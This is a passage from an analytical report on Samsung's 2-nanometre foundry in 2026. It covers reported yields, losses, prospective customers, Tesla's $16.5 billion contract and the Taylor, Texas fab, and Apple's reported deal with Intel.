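| August 2026 | 2-nanometre process | Near 55% | Tom's Hardware |
| 28 September 2026 | SF2 | Close to 60% | 鲍, citing ChosunBiz |

The reported yields differ most for late 2025. In September 2025 the press put the yield of the Exynos 2600 at about 50%, but the SamMobile article of March 2026 gives only about 20% for the process in the second half of 2025. The gap may arise because some sources count every die that works, while others count only those that are also fast and efficient enough to sell. The figures may also refer to different products.

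The figures for 2026 agree more closely, putting the yield at about 50% in January and nearly 60% in September. That is slow progress for a process in mass production. TechInsights' range is consistent with the press reports but too wide to confirm any one of them. Samsung told investors in October that it was still working to stabilise the 2-nanometre yield.

Calculating defect density from these yields requires the die area. If the Exynos 2600 measured 1 cm², a typical size for a phone processor, a 60% yield would imply 0.51 defects per square centimetre under the Poisson model. The 70% yield reported for 18A in November would imply 0.36 for a die of the same size. But if the Exynos die were 1.4 cm² and Intel's were 1 cm², the two processes would have about the same defect density. The published yields therefore do not show which process is better.

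If a process yields 60% on 1 cm² dies, fewer than 2% of 8 cm² dies would be free of defects, or about 9% if defects cluster. Even with spare cores, SF2 at this yield suits phone processors and small chiplets far better than large AI dies.

Bitcoin-mining chips are usually much smaller than phone processors, so random defects should ruin a smaller share of them. At a defect density that gives a 1 cm² die a 50% yield, a 0.25 cm² die should yield 84%, yet the reported yield for mining chips is 60%. Mining chips run at very low voltages to save electricity, and some may fail because their transistors vary too much rather than because of defects. If so, lowering the defect density would solve only part of Samsung's problem. The two yields may also not be comparable, or one may be wrong.

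Reports also differ on how high the yield has to be. A Korean report relayed by PhoneArena described 60% as a barrier keeping large customers away. Wccftech gave 70% as Samsung's target for the Exynos 2600. Tom's Hardware wrote that 55% was too low for Samsung to run an advanced node at a profit.

### Customers who left

Samsung has made advanced chips for Qualcomm and Nvidia before. It made Nvidia's GeForce RTX 30 gaming processors on an 8-nanometre process in 2020, but Nvidia moved the next generation to TSMC in 2022.

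Qualcomm's departure the same year was more damaging because it allowed a fairly direct comparison. Qualcomm had launched the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 on Samsung's 4-nanometre process, and within months it released the 8+ Gen 1, which was largely the same design but made by TSMC. It advertised processor cores that were 10% faster and up to 30% more power-efficient. Some of the gain may have come from improvements to the layout, but it was far larger than the 2% to 3% difference in battery life that Apple reported between its two versions of the A9.

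Samsung's 3-nanometre process then failed to win back customers. Samsung used the first version mostly to make chips for cryptocurrency mining, according to Tom's Hardware's *The race to 2nm process technology heats up*. Wccftech writes that the 3-nanometre yield never passed 30%, which kept customers away. PhoneArena reports that Samsung eventually stabilised the yield, but too late for its own flagship phone. The Galaxy S25 of 2025 used a Snapdragon processor made by TSMC because Samsung could not make enough of its own.

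This history makes designers cautious about Samsung's forecasts. SF2P may be a good process, but a company has to commit its engineers to it before seeing high-volume results. If the yield is lower than forecast, the company could miss a product launch and would have little chance of getting wafers from TSMC at short notice.

### Losses and full factories

Samsung's foundry has lost billions of dollars a year since 2022. In June 2026 it was expected to make a profit by the third quarter, according to *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026), but it did not. *삼성전자 107조 벌었는데···이익 99% 반도체 쏠림* (고, 2026) reported that the foundry and System LSI, the division that designs Exynos chips, were both still losing money.

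Samsung does not publish separate accounts for the foundry, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the foundry's loss. *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung's whole chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter. *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* (고, 2026) reports that memory alone earned about 110 trillion won. The rest of the chip business, mainly the foundry and System LSI, therefore lost roughly 3.5 trillion won, or $2.5 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar. That was about half of its revenue of 6.4 trillion won, while Intel's foundry lost 28% of its revenue in the same quarter. The estimate is sensitive to rounding in the memory figure, and it does not show how much of the loss came from the foundry.

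Samsung can afford such losses because its memory business is very profitable. Customers have less reason to fear that its foundry will run out of money than they do with Intel's, though Samsung could still decide to invest more in memory instead.

The losses continued even though the factories were filling up. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, reported in August that the foundry could approach full use in the second half of the year after a long period with too few orders. Much of the new work is on the older 4-nanometre process, so high utilisation is weak evidence that designers trust SF2. According to a DIGITIMES report cited by 박 (2026), in *퀄컴과 길어진 협상…HBM4가 바꾼 삼성전자 파운드리 셈법*, Samsung uses more than half of its 4-nanometre capacity to make base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

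*삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung expects demand for its processes of 8 nanometres and below to greatly exceed capacity in 2027, pushing utilisation above 100%. Samsung also expects AI and other high-performance chips to bring in more than half of foundry revenue. These forecasts do not cover profit. 鲍 reports a common view in the market that the foundry's break-even depends on how quickly Samsung can fill its new factory in Taylor, Texas.

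### Customers in late 2026

Samsung said in October that it would win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, and that the projects it won in the third quarter included one from a large cloud company, which it did not name. A project can be anything from a small mining chip to a high-volume processor, so the number of projects is a poor guide to the number of wafers.

| Customer | Product | Status | Basis |
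|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud company, unnamed | 2-nanometre project | Won | Samsung's statement |
| Canaan and MicroBT | Bitcoin-mining chips | In production | Press report |
| Arm, ADTechnology and Rebellions | Joint project on SF2P | In development | Press report |
| Broadcom | 2-nanometre chips | Agreement reported, orders uncertain | Press reports |
| Anthropic | Its own AI chip | Contract reported | Unnamed sources |
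| Qualcomm | Phone processor | In talks | Qualcomm's statement and press reports |
| Google | Part of an AI processor; server processor | In talks; under consideration | Unnamed sources and press reports |
| Amazon | Server processor | Under consideration | Press reports |
| Nvidia, AMD and BYD | Not specified | Orders or talks | Press report |

Qualcomm had come closest to an order that would repair Samsung's reputation. In January, Deutsche Bank's analysts had named Qualcomm and AMD as the companies most likely to consider Samsung. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said that month that Qualcomm was negotiating with Samsung and had finished the design work. Qualcomm had therefore already done much of the engineering that makes changing foundry slow. Nine months later it still had no final contract because the two companies disagreed about price and other terms, according to 박.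 In *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist*, Wang (2026) adds that yield and process tuning were also unresolved.

Price is hard to settle because Samsung may have to charge much less than TSMC to match its cost per working chip. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. If TSMC gets an 80% yield on a phone processor and Samsung gets 60%, Samsung has to charge $22,500 per wafer to match that cost. If the Samsung die is also 25% larger, the price falls to about $18,000. Samsung once accepted cheap orders to fill its factories, but it has less need to now that the shortage at TSMC has made customers more interested. It is also less willing to compensate them for a lower yield, and in July it reportedly raised some prices by 10% to 15%.

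고 reported a strategic agreement between Broadcom and Samsung on 26 October, but six days earlier *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) had described Broadcom's 2-nanometre orders as only potential and dependent on production at Taylor. Such an agreement can precede an order by years, so Broadcom should not yet count as a volume customer.

*Samsung eyes marquee AI win as Anthropic explores custom chip beyond Nvidia* (Li, 2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, was exploring a custom chip and had talked to Samsung about making it. Less than two weeks later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that Samsung had won the contract. Even if that is right, Anthropic was at an early stage in July. C.C. Wei estimates that a first product on a new process takes two to three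 years, which would put Anthropic's chip in 2028 or 2029.

Nvidia and AMD are even less certain customers. The headline of TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* lists Nvidia and Qualcomm as new clients. But the Nikkei Asia report it is based on lists Nvidia, AMD, Google, Tesla and BYD together as companies that had either placed orders or were negotiating. Qualcomm was still negotiating three months later.

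Google's plans show how a chip designer can use Samsung without relying on it for the most difficult die. The Information reported in June that TSMC would make the main computing part of a future Google AI processor, code-named Icefish, while Samsung might make a component that helps connect it to memory (AsiaOne, *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip*, 2026). By July, Samsung was considering hiring outside engineers to lay out an input/output die for Google's tenth-generation TPU because 2-nanometre work was stretching its staff (Wang, *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows*, 2026). A shortage of experienced engineers could limit how many customers Samsung can take on at once, regardless of its yield.

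Google and Amazon may also use Samsung for their server processors, Axion 3 and Graviton 6. Both chips are due in the second half of 2027, but volume orders at Samsung would start only in 2028, according to TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026). TSMC would probably make the first batches. AI agents are increasing demand for server processors. Data centres used to have about one server processor for every eight AI accelerators and are moving towards one for every one or two. Samsung could therefore win a large order as an additional supplier without taking existing work from TSMC. As of 2 December, Amazon and Google were still only considering Samsung, according to Lee's *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (2026).

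## Tesla's contract with Samsung

Tesla is the only large company linked to Samsung's 2-nanometre process that has a contract with a published value. It signed the contract in July 2025, six months before the reports about Apple, Nvidia and other TSMC customers. The deal gave Samsung a main customer for its factory in Taylor, Texas, which had been unfinished for lack of orders.

### What Samsung disclosed and what Musk added

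On 28 July 2025 Samsung announced a large foundry order from a customer it did not name. Bloomberg reported, citing an unnamed source, that the customer was Tesla, and Musk confirmed it on X the same day, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla then agreed to be named, and Samsung updated its regulatory filing on 31 July.

Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025) gives the contract's value as 22.76 trillion won, or about $16.5 billion. The contract took effect on 24 July 2025 and runs to 31 December 2033. Tesla makes no advance payment. Samsung is keeping the main terms confidential until the contract ends. It warned investors that the value and period might change and that the parties might terminate the contract.

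Samsung's updated filing describes the deal only as contract manufacturing of semiconductors and does not mention any process, chip or factory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Foundry bags $16.5B contract with Tesla* (2025) nevertheless attributes the use of the 2-nanometre process to Samsung's filing. Musk revealed which chip the contract was for when he wrote that Samsung's Texas factory would be "dedicated" to AI6, Tesla's next-generation chip, as Daum's *Samsung to produce Tesla's next-gen AI chips in $16.5b foundry breakthrough* reports.

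Musk made two more claims that do not appear in the filing. He wrote that the $16.5 billion was a minimum and that actual output would probably be several times higher. He also wrote that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient, and that he would walk the production line himself to speed up progress.

Musk's claim about the minimum is the hardest to assess. In an ordinary minimum-purchase contract, the customer pays a penalty if it orders too little. Samsung warned that the value may vary, but that neither confirms nor rules out such a clause. Musk also had an interest in making the deal sound large, because he was promising investors very large numbers of self-driving cars and robots.

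Samsung now plans to make an earlier Tesla chip, AI5, at the factory first, so his claim that the factory would be dedicated to AI6 no longer fits its plans. Liang also links possible Broadcom orders to the factory's 2-nanometre output.

It would be unusual for Samsung to let Tesla help on the production line, because foundries guard their methods and serve customers that compete with one another. Samsung could allow this more easily in a factory with no other customers. It is unclear how much Tesla could contribute, since it has designed chips for years but never manufactured them at an advanced node.

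### How large the contract is

The contract lasts a little over eight years and five months, so it is worth an average of about $1.96 billion a year, or about 16% of the foundry revenue of $12.6 billion that Samsung had in 2025. Most of the money should come later than this average implies, because the Taylor plant will not make chips in volume until 2027. If Tesla pays the full sum between mid-2027 and the end of 2033, the average rises to about $2.5 billion a year, or 20% of the foundry's 2025 revenue.

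The contract is worth 7.6% of Samsung's company-wide revenue in 2024, according to Samsung's filing, but it covers more than eight years of orders. The yearly average is only 0.9% of that revenue, so the contract matters much more to the foundry than to the company as a whole.

The contract is also small compared with TSMC's business. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, TSMC takes in $1.96 billion in about four days and $16.5 billion in about a month. If a wafer costs $20,000, revenue of $2.5 billion a year would pay for about 10,000 wafers a month. TSMC's planned Kumamoto plant should have one and a half times that capacity.

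The contract alone could not have made Samsung's foundry profitable. Sohail's *Samsung Aims To Make Its Foundry Business Profitable By 2027* cites industry estimates that the foundry was losing up to $1.36 billion a quarter, or $5.4 billion a year at that rate. Even if filling Tesla's orders had cost Samsung nothing, their average yearly revenue would have covered little more than a third of a loss of that size.

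### AI4, AI5 and AI6

Tesla designs the processors that run its driving software. They do inference, which means they apply a trained AI model to new data, such as images from a car's cameras. A chip in a car or robot has a tight power limit because it runs on a battery and lacks a data centre's cooling.

The table below draws on HotHardware's *Samsung Scores Massive $16.5 Billion AI Chip Deal With Elon Musk's Tesla* for AI4. For the newer chips, it draws on two later reports, *消息称特斯拉AI5芯片已在三星得州工厂试产，采用2nm工艺* (金融界, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, and *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026), which covers Tesla's July 2026 earnings call.

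| Chip | Use | Manufacturer | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4 | Driving software in current Tesla cars | Samsung, on a 7-nanometre process | In production |
| AI5 | Cars, the Cybercab robotaxi, Optimus robots, data centres | TSMC and Samsung | Prototypes; Musk expects volume production around mid-2027 |
| AI6 | Successor to AI5, for self-driving and other uses outside data centres | Samsung, at Taylor | In development |

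Samsung was therefore already a supplier to Tesla when they signed the contract. Tesla's engineers had designed a chip to Samsung's rules and taken it through production and automotive testing, although on a much older process. A company such as Apple or Nvidia, which now relies on TSMC for its main chips, would have more to learn about working with Samsung.

It is unclear whether the $16.5 billion contract covers AI5. EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* describes the contract as covering AI6, which agrees with what Musk wrote in 2025. 황 and 金融界 mention the contract in connection with AI5. If AI5 is a separate order, Tesla's total commitment to Samsung exceeds $16.5 billion. If AI5 is part of the same contract, Samsung may receive some of the money earlier, with no increase in the total.

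### How AI5 came to have two manufacturers

When Musk announced the contract, he said that TSMC would make AI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona. By October he wanted Samsung to make the chip as well. He told investors that Tesla aimed to have more AI5 chips than its cars and robots needed, because it could use the rest in data centres. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reported around the same time that Samsung was preparing to make both AI5 and AI6 at Taylor.

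Tesla added Samsung as a second manufacturer of its AI5 chip without dropping TSMC. It had to pay for a second layout, but it gained output and some protection if either foundry had trouble. Apple had also used both foundries for its A9 chip, although the AI5 layouts have to fit factories that differ more from each other than the A9's did.

Musk said the TSMC and Samsung versions of AI5 will differ slightly because the two companies "translate designs to physical form differently" (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, The Korea Times). The two dies can therefore differ in size, power use and maximum speed. Tesla wants its software to behave identically on both.

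This aim limits how much Tesla can gain from the better version. Car buyers cannot choose who makes the chip, and Tesla will not want to maintain two versions of its driving software, so it has to design the software for whichever chip is slower or uses more power. If Samsung's version turned out much worse, Tesla could use it mainly in data centres, where differences in power use are easier to manage than in a robot.

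In April 2026 Musk announced that Tesla had taped out AI5 and thanked both foundries. The chip in his photograph was marked "KR 2613", which Nam interprets as a prototype made in Korea in the 13th week of the year. First chips usually arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, so Tesla would have sent that design to the factory by January.

In July James Kim, a principal engineer at Samsung's foundry, wrote on LinkedIn that the "Tesla-Samsung AI5 chip" had taped out and that Samsung would make it at Taylor on its latest 2-nanometre process. He deleted the post after the press reported it, and Samsung declined to comment. The July design was probably not the one in Musk's photograph. Samsung may have made the spring prototype on another process or from an earlier layout, then adapted the design for Taylor. Before Kim's post, some observers had expected Samsung to use its 2-nanometre process for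 Tesla only from AI6 onwards.

Nam treats the choice of process as support for the market's belief that Samsung's 2-nanometre yield had passed 60%. This is weak evidence, because a tape-out comes before the factory has produced the chip and a designer may accept a low yield at first. AI5 is also much larger than the Exynos 2600, the phone processor behind most of the published yields. Musk has said AI5 fits in half of the largest area that a lithography machine can print, or about 4.3 cm². If Samsung gets a 60% yield on 1 cm² dies, 11% to 20% of 4.3 cm² dies would be free of defects, depending on how strongly the defects cluster. Tesla can make some of the other dies usable by building in spare circuits, but AI5 will still be a far harder test of the process than the Exynos 2600.

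### The Taylor factory before the contract

In October 2021 Samsung told investors that it was considering a new factory in the United States. Kim reports in *Samsung Electronics "Foundry Production Capacity to Triple by 2026"* that Samsung planned to have nearly three times as much foundry capacity in 2026 as in 2017. A month later it chose to build the factory in Taylor, a small city near its existing chip factory in Austin. Samsung said it would invest $17 billion and start production in the second half of 2024.

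Samsung began building the Taylor plant in 2022 and expected to make 4-nanometre chips there. But by 2024, companies that wanted such chips could mostly get them from TSMC or from Samsung's plants in Korea. Samsung postponed the opening to 2026 and reportedly delayed deliveries of lithography machines because it had no large customer for the plant.

Waiting was expensive, but probably cheaper than filling the cleanroom with tools, which begin to lose value once installed. It also let Samsung switch Taylor from 4-nanometre to 2-nanometre production, which needs some different equipment, before it had installed a full set of tools for the older node.

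In April 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed paying up to $6.4 billion toward the cost of Samsung's projects in Texas, which then included two advanced fabs and a packaging plant at Taylor. The final award in December was up to $4.745 billion, because Samsung had cut its planned investment from more than $40 billion to $37 billion. The grant covers about 13% of the investment, and the government pays it in stages as Samsung reaches agreed milestones.

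The subsidy lowered the cost of the Taylor factory but did not solve its main problem, a lack of orders. The factory still had no large customer when Samsung and the Commerce Department completed the award. The contract with Tesla came seven months later.

### From the contract to the first wafers

Samsung resumed work on the plant soon after signing. Samsung (2025) reported record foundry orders for the third quarter of 2025, mainly for advanced nodes, and planned to begin operations at Taylor in 2026. Financial News (2025) attributes the record to large 2-nanometre orders. Samsung signed the Tesla contract that quarter, so Tesla's order probably made up much of the record.

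In April 2026 Samsung held a ceremony at Taylor to mark the arrival of production equipment, according to 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026). The AI5 tape-out followed in July. In September the Seoul Economic Daily, citing industry sources, reported that Taylor had started processing 2-nanometre wafers for AI5 prototypes. Samsung had planned to start the plant around November, but it reportedly moved the prototypes forward because its advanced lines in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, Korea, were full and Tesla wanted AI5 sooner.

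In November, however, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* that Samsung was still installing and testing equipment and might begin trial runs in the second half of December. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) carried the same timetable from the news agency ANI. This timetable seems to conflict with the reports that the factory was making prototypes in September.

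The reports probably describe different stages of the same work. The September report concerns some of the factory's lines, while Wang writes of trial runs across the whole plant. Engineers start up a new fab in parts, installing a group of machines, running test wafers through them and adjusting the settings before the rest of the equipment is ready. They can also send wafers to another factory for steps the new one cannot yet perform. Samsung could therefore have processed some AI5 wafers at Taylor in September without having a complete production line there.

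The September report is still the weaker of the two, because it comes from unnamed sources and Samsung has not confirmed that Taylor had finished any working AI5 chips. 권 (2026) wrote in *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로* as late as 27 November that the first fab had begun to operate its cleanroom and bring in equipment. That description fits a plant early in installation better than one close to regular production.

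The reports all place volume production in 2027 but differ on when. EconoTimes gives early 2027 for full-scale production. In July Musk expected AI5 to reach high volume around the middle of 2027. According to 권, Samsung said on its October call that a large customer's new 2-nanometre product would enter mass production in the second half of 2027. Samsung did not name the customer, but the description fits Tesla.

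The second half of 2027 looks like the most realistic date for volume production. Samsung has direct knowledge of its own schedule, and a plant that begins full trial runs in late December would have very little time to stabilise its yield by early 2027. Tesla also has to qualify the chips for use in cars. Production would then begin at least two years after the contract and about three years later than Samsung planned in 2021. Two years is at the fast end of C.C. Wei's estimate for a first product on a new process, and Tesla had the advantage of knowing the foundry.

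Reports also differ on which chip Taylor will make first. Free Press Journal names AI6, perhaps because Musk linked that chip to the contract. Kim's post and the reports on the September prototypes are all about AI5, so AI5 will almost certainly come first.

### What the contract shows about the shortage

Tesla's contract is weak evidence that customers were leaving TSMC because they could not get enough wafers. TSMC's AI customers had faced tight supply since well before July 2025, but Tesla still expected TSMC to make all of its AI5 chips. It chose Samsung, a foundry it had used before, to make AI6 in a new factory near Tesla's headquarters. Tesla could also bargain hard, because Samsung had an almost finished building and no large customer for it.

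Tesla's later decision to have Samsung make AI5 as well is better evidence that it was concerned about supply. Musk wanted more chips than he thought he needed, and a second foundry was an obvious way to get them. But Tesla was increasing its total orders and kept TSMC as a manufacturer, so its case does not show what Nvidia or Apple would do with chips that only TSMC has made so far.

The contract is evidence that an anchor customer can get a factory equipped. An anchor customer places an order large and long enough to justify installing the equipment, which can then make the plant attractive to smaller customers. Before signing the contract in July 2025, Samsung had land, a building and a promised subsidy, but it was still delaying the machines. It was moving them in within nine months of signing.

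In July 2026 Kim Jaejune, an executive in Samsung's memory division, said that the company would start building a second fab at Taylor before the end of the year and aim for production by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). 권 reports that the building should be about 50% larger than the first. People in the industry think Samsung may use it for its 1.4-nanometre process, according to 金融界. A building-industry account posted on LinkedIn that construction began in November, but this is less certain than Samsung's plan.

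Tesla's contract only partly explains Samsung's expansion. It is most clearly connected with the first fab, because Samsung restarted work there before most of the other prospective orders appeared. Demand for AI chips rose sharply after the contract, and TSMC's shortage made other companies more willing to talk to Samsung. The second fab is a response to this wider demand, since Samsung said in July that it could not add advanced capacity fast enough. Samsung was also considering further fabs because more customers were asking about its 1.4-nanometre process.

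Tesla's contract also cannot pay for the Taylor fab on its own. EconoTimes reports that Samsung has invested more than $17 billion in Taylor and will spread the cost of the equipment over five years, starting when it delivers chips to customers. If machines make up the usual 70% to 80% of $17 billion, their depreciation will be $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. Tesla's contract brings in about $2.5 billion a year even if all the payments fall after mid-2027. That would roughly cover the machines and leave nothing for staff, materials, power or the building. The subsidy will reduce the cost somewhat, but Samsung still needs other customers or much larger orders from Tesla.

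Samsung may already have some of those customers. EconoTimes reports that Samsung has assigned all of the first fab's planned capacity, but it does not name the customers besides Tesla or say how many have signed contracts. If the report is right, a TSMC customer that wants American 2-nanometre wafers from Samsung may have to wait for the second fab. In January, Deutsche Bank's analysts considered Taylor the most likely first choice for such customers.

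Samsung's dependence on Tesla brings risks as well. Tesla has paid nothing in advance, and it may need fewer chips than Musk predicts if its robots and robotaxis sell slowly. On Tesla's July call, Karn Budhiraj, the vice president in charge of its supply chain, said that Samsung's factory would do a substantial part of the work on future projects. This suggests that Tesla intends to keep using Samsung, but by then Musk was also planning his own chip factory.

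### Terafab

Musk raised the idea of Terafab at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. He argued that his suppliers could not meet Tesla's needs even at maximum output, and he spoke of a factory that would start at least 100,000 wafers a month. If it cost as much per wafer of monthly capacity as TSMC's Kumamoto plant, the factory would cost more than $110 billion, well above TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026. That estimate may be low, because Kumamoto will make 3-nanometre chips and construction is cheaper in Japan than in the United States.

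Intel joined the Terafab project in April 2026, and the plan is to use Intel's 14A process. Intel can supply manufacturing knowledge that Tesla and Musk's other companies lack, while Terafab would give 14A a large user outside Intel. The arrangement differs from Tesla's contract with Samsung because Terafab has no finished building and 14A is still in development. Intel's own factories should start volume production on 14A in 2028, and Terafab could hardly do so earlier.

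On 3 October, Shilov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* that Musk had confirmed talks with TSMC about working together on Terafab, but TSMC had not commented. Intel was still the only other named partner, and Terafab was to supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, Musk's AI company. Four days later, Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the project and made clear that he wanted to run it himself (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). He suggested that another company might sublease part of the cleanroom instead. Intel reaffirmed its 14A deal.

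On TSMC's call of 15 October, Wei confirmed the talks but insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant it used. A sublease could satisfy both this condition and Musk's wish to run Terafab. Musk's companies could own the site and run one part of it with Intel's process, while TSMC rented a separate cleanroom and used only its own staff there. The two operations would have to be kept strictly separate, because TSMC would not want Intel's engineers near its process.

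Cleanroom space limits TSMC's output, and renting a hall that another company has built could save it part of the construction time. TSMC is also looking at other sites in Texas. 권 reports that it has applied for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, about 130 kilometres from Taylor. TSMC has not decided whether to build the plant, which would make chips at 2 nanometres and below.

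If Terafab supplies only Musk's companies, other TSMC customers would benefit only indirectly. If Tesla's chips moved there, TSMC could sell the freed wafers to companies such as Nvidia. By Wei's figures, Terafab could not reach full output before late 2029, and a first-time factory owner might well take longer than TSMC. It therefore could not ease the shortage of 2026 and 2027.

Samsung's contract with Tesla runs to the end of 2033, so Terafab could be competing with Samsung for Tesla's chips during the last few years. EconoTimes reports that, according to a portfolio manager at the investment firm Capital Group, Musk offered to commit to long-term purchases of memory chips from Samsung and to help finance new factories, but Samsung turned down both proposals.

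## Apple and other customers at Intel

Intel has no published foundry contract comparable to Tesla's with Samsung. Its most important prospect is Apple. The evidence for a deal comes from analysts who survey Apple's suppliers, newspaper reports based on unnamed sources, and an announcement by the US president. Neither company had confirmed a deal as of 19 November 2026, according to Stan.

### Apple's basic Mac processor

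On 28 November 2025 Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's supply chain, wrote on X that Apple had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Intel and received version 0.9.1 of the 18A-P design kit. In the post, which a user quoted on SemiWiki, he added that Apple's simulations of speed, power and area were going as expected. He said Apple was waiting for versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the kit and planned for Intel to start shipping Apple's lowest-end M-series processor in the second or third quarter of 2027, but warned that the date depended on development after the final kit arrived.

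Apple used this processor mainly in the MacBook Air and iPad Pro, which together sold about 20 million units in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Kuo expected 15 to 20 million units a year in 2026 and 2027 because Apple was about to introduce a cheaper MacBook with an iPhone-class processor.

Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the size of the order. If the die measures 1.5 cm² and Intel's defect density is the one implied by a 70% yield on a 1 cm² die, each wafer would give about 240 working chips, and Apple would need 5,000 to 7,000 wafers a month. That is less than half of what TSMC plans to make at its second Kumamoto plant.

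A small chip that sells in large numbers is a sensible first product for both companies. A small die suits a process that still has many defects, and high volume helps Intel's engineers reduce them. Apple already sells some basic M-series chips with part of the graphics processor switched off, so it can use some of the faulty dies. If the redesign cost $200 million and the chip sold for three years, the redesign would add only $3 to $5 to the cost of each chip.

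A failure at Intel would also do Apple limited harm. A late or slow Intel chip would hurt MacBook Air sales, while a shortage of the newest iPhone processor would spoil Apple's main launch of the year. Apple could protect itself further by having TSMC make a version of the same chip, but it would still need scarce TSMC wafers.

Other analysts made similar forecasts. Jeff Pu and Evan Lee of GF Securities also expected Intel to make M-series chips from 2027 and predicted orders for non-Pro iPhone processors in 2028, according to iClarified's *Intel Predicted to Win Orders for Non-Pro iPhone Chips in 2028* (2025). LaPedus's *Analyst* quotes John Vinh of KeyBanc Capital Markets, who wrote that his firm's checks showed Intel had already "landed" Apple for low-end M-series chips. All these analysts draw on contacts in the supply chain and may have heard the same story, so their agreement is weaker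 evidence than it seems.

### The preliminary agreement of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple and Intel had reached a preliminary agreement for Intel to make some of the processors in Apple's devices, after more than a year of talks. But Quartz (2026) wrote that the companies had only recently worked out a formal deal, and SiliconANGLE's *Intel shares jump on reported chip production deal with Apple* (2026) reported that they had signed a contract "in recent months". A preliminary agreement can be formal and signed but still leave the price, volume and product undecided. The Journal could not tell which products the agreement covered, and both companies declined to comment.

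By then, Apple had a strong reason to look for another manufacturer. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, had just told investors that the company could not get enough A19 and A19 Pro processors from TSMC to meet iPhone 17 demand, according to MacRumors' *Apple Could Soon Be Buying iPhone and Mac Chips*.

Six days after the newspaper's report, Kuo wrote that Apple had begun small-scale tests of low-end and older iPhone, iPad and Mac processors on the 18A-P family, and that about 80% of the planned order was for iPhones. He expected production to rise in 2027 and 2028 and decline in 2029, in line with the process's life cycle. He still expected TSMC to make more than 90% of Apple's chips. Christoffel (2026), in *Intel is now making iPhone chips for Apple, per report*, interpreted the tests as initial production, but Kuo's description suggests a much earlier stage. MacRumors' *Intel is Testing Production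 of Some iPhone, iPad, and Mac Chips* (2026) notes that Kuo did not name any particular chip.

Kuo's new figures do not fit his earlier ones. Apple sold almost 250 million iPhones in 2025. If iPhones account for 80% of the devices that need these processors, Apple buys roughly 310 million a year, and Intel's share would be at most 31 million. Only about 6 million of those would be for Macs and iPads, far fewer than the 15 to 20 million in Kuo's November post. Apple may have moved the plan towards iPhones, or Intel may now be expected to make only part of the M-series order. Kuo could also be measuring TSMC's share by value, in which case Intel could make a larger number of cheap chips.

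Making even 31 million chips a year at Intel would free little of TSMC's capacity. Assuming a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, TSMC would need about 5,000 wafers a month to make them, or 3% of its target for N3 capacity. Those wafers would matter more to Apple, which could use them for its newer phones.

### When Apple could ship the chips

Kuo's timetable is fast. Malcolm Penn, head of the research firm Future Horizons, told Reuters that the first chips would take two to three years at best, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple-Intel chip deal makes strategic sense but production is years away* (2026). He allowed two years to design such a processor and four months to produce it. He was speaking in June 2026, so that would put the first chips in late 2028.

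But Apple started before June 2026. It had a nearly complete kit by November 2025, and Intel delivered version 1.0 of the 18A-P kit at the end of that year. Counting from then, Penn's 28 months would end in spring 2028. Intel took only 18 months to go from the final 18A kit to the launch of Panther Lake. At that pace, Apple's first chip would arrive in mid-2027, as Kuo forecast. Apple's engineers are at least as capable as Intel's, but they have to learn backside power delivery and Intel's design rules. The first chips could arrive in the second half of 2027, but high volume is more likely in 2028.

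Kuo expected orders to decline in 2029, so if volume production slipped by a year, Intel would lose much of its time to recover its costs. Kuo also wrote that Intel was aiming for yields of 50% to 60% or higher by 2027, according to iClarified's *Apple Begins Testing Intel Production for iPhone, iPad, and Mac Chips* (2026). If TSMC's yield on the same chip were 80%, Intel at 50% to 60% would have to charge 25% to 38% less per wafer to match TSMC's cost per working chip. The 70% yield that Shilov reported for 18A in November 2026 would reduce the discount to about 13%, but only if it applied to dies of the same size.

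### Trump's announcement

President Donald Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel in a Truth Social post on 18 June 2026, writing that Intel would help "design and build" Apple's chips in the United States. *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (Goswami, 2026) reports that the post surprised Intel's executives, according to a person familiar with the matter. That person confirmed only that the companies had been talking for months. Trump was probably wrong that Intel would help design Apple's processors, since nothing else suggests it.

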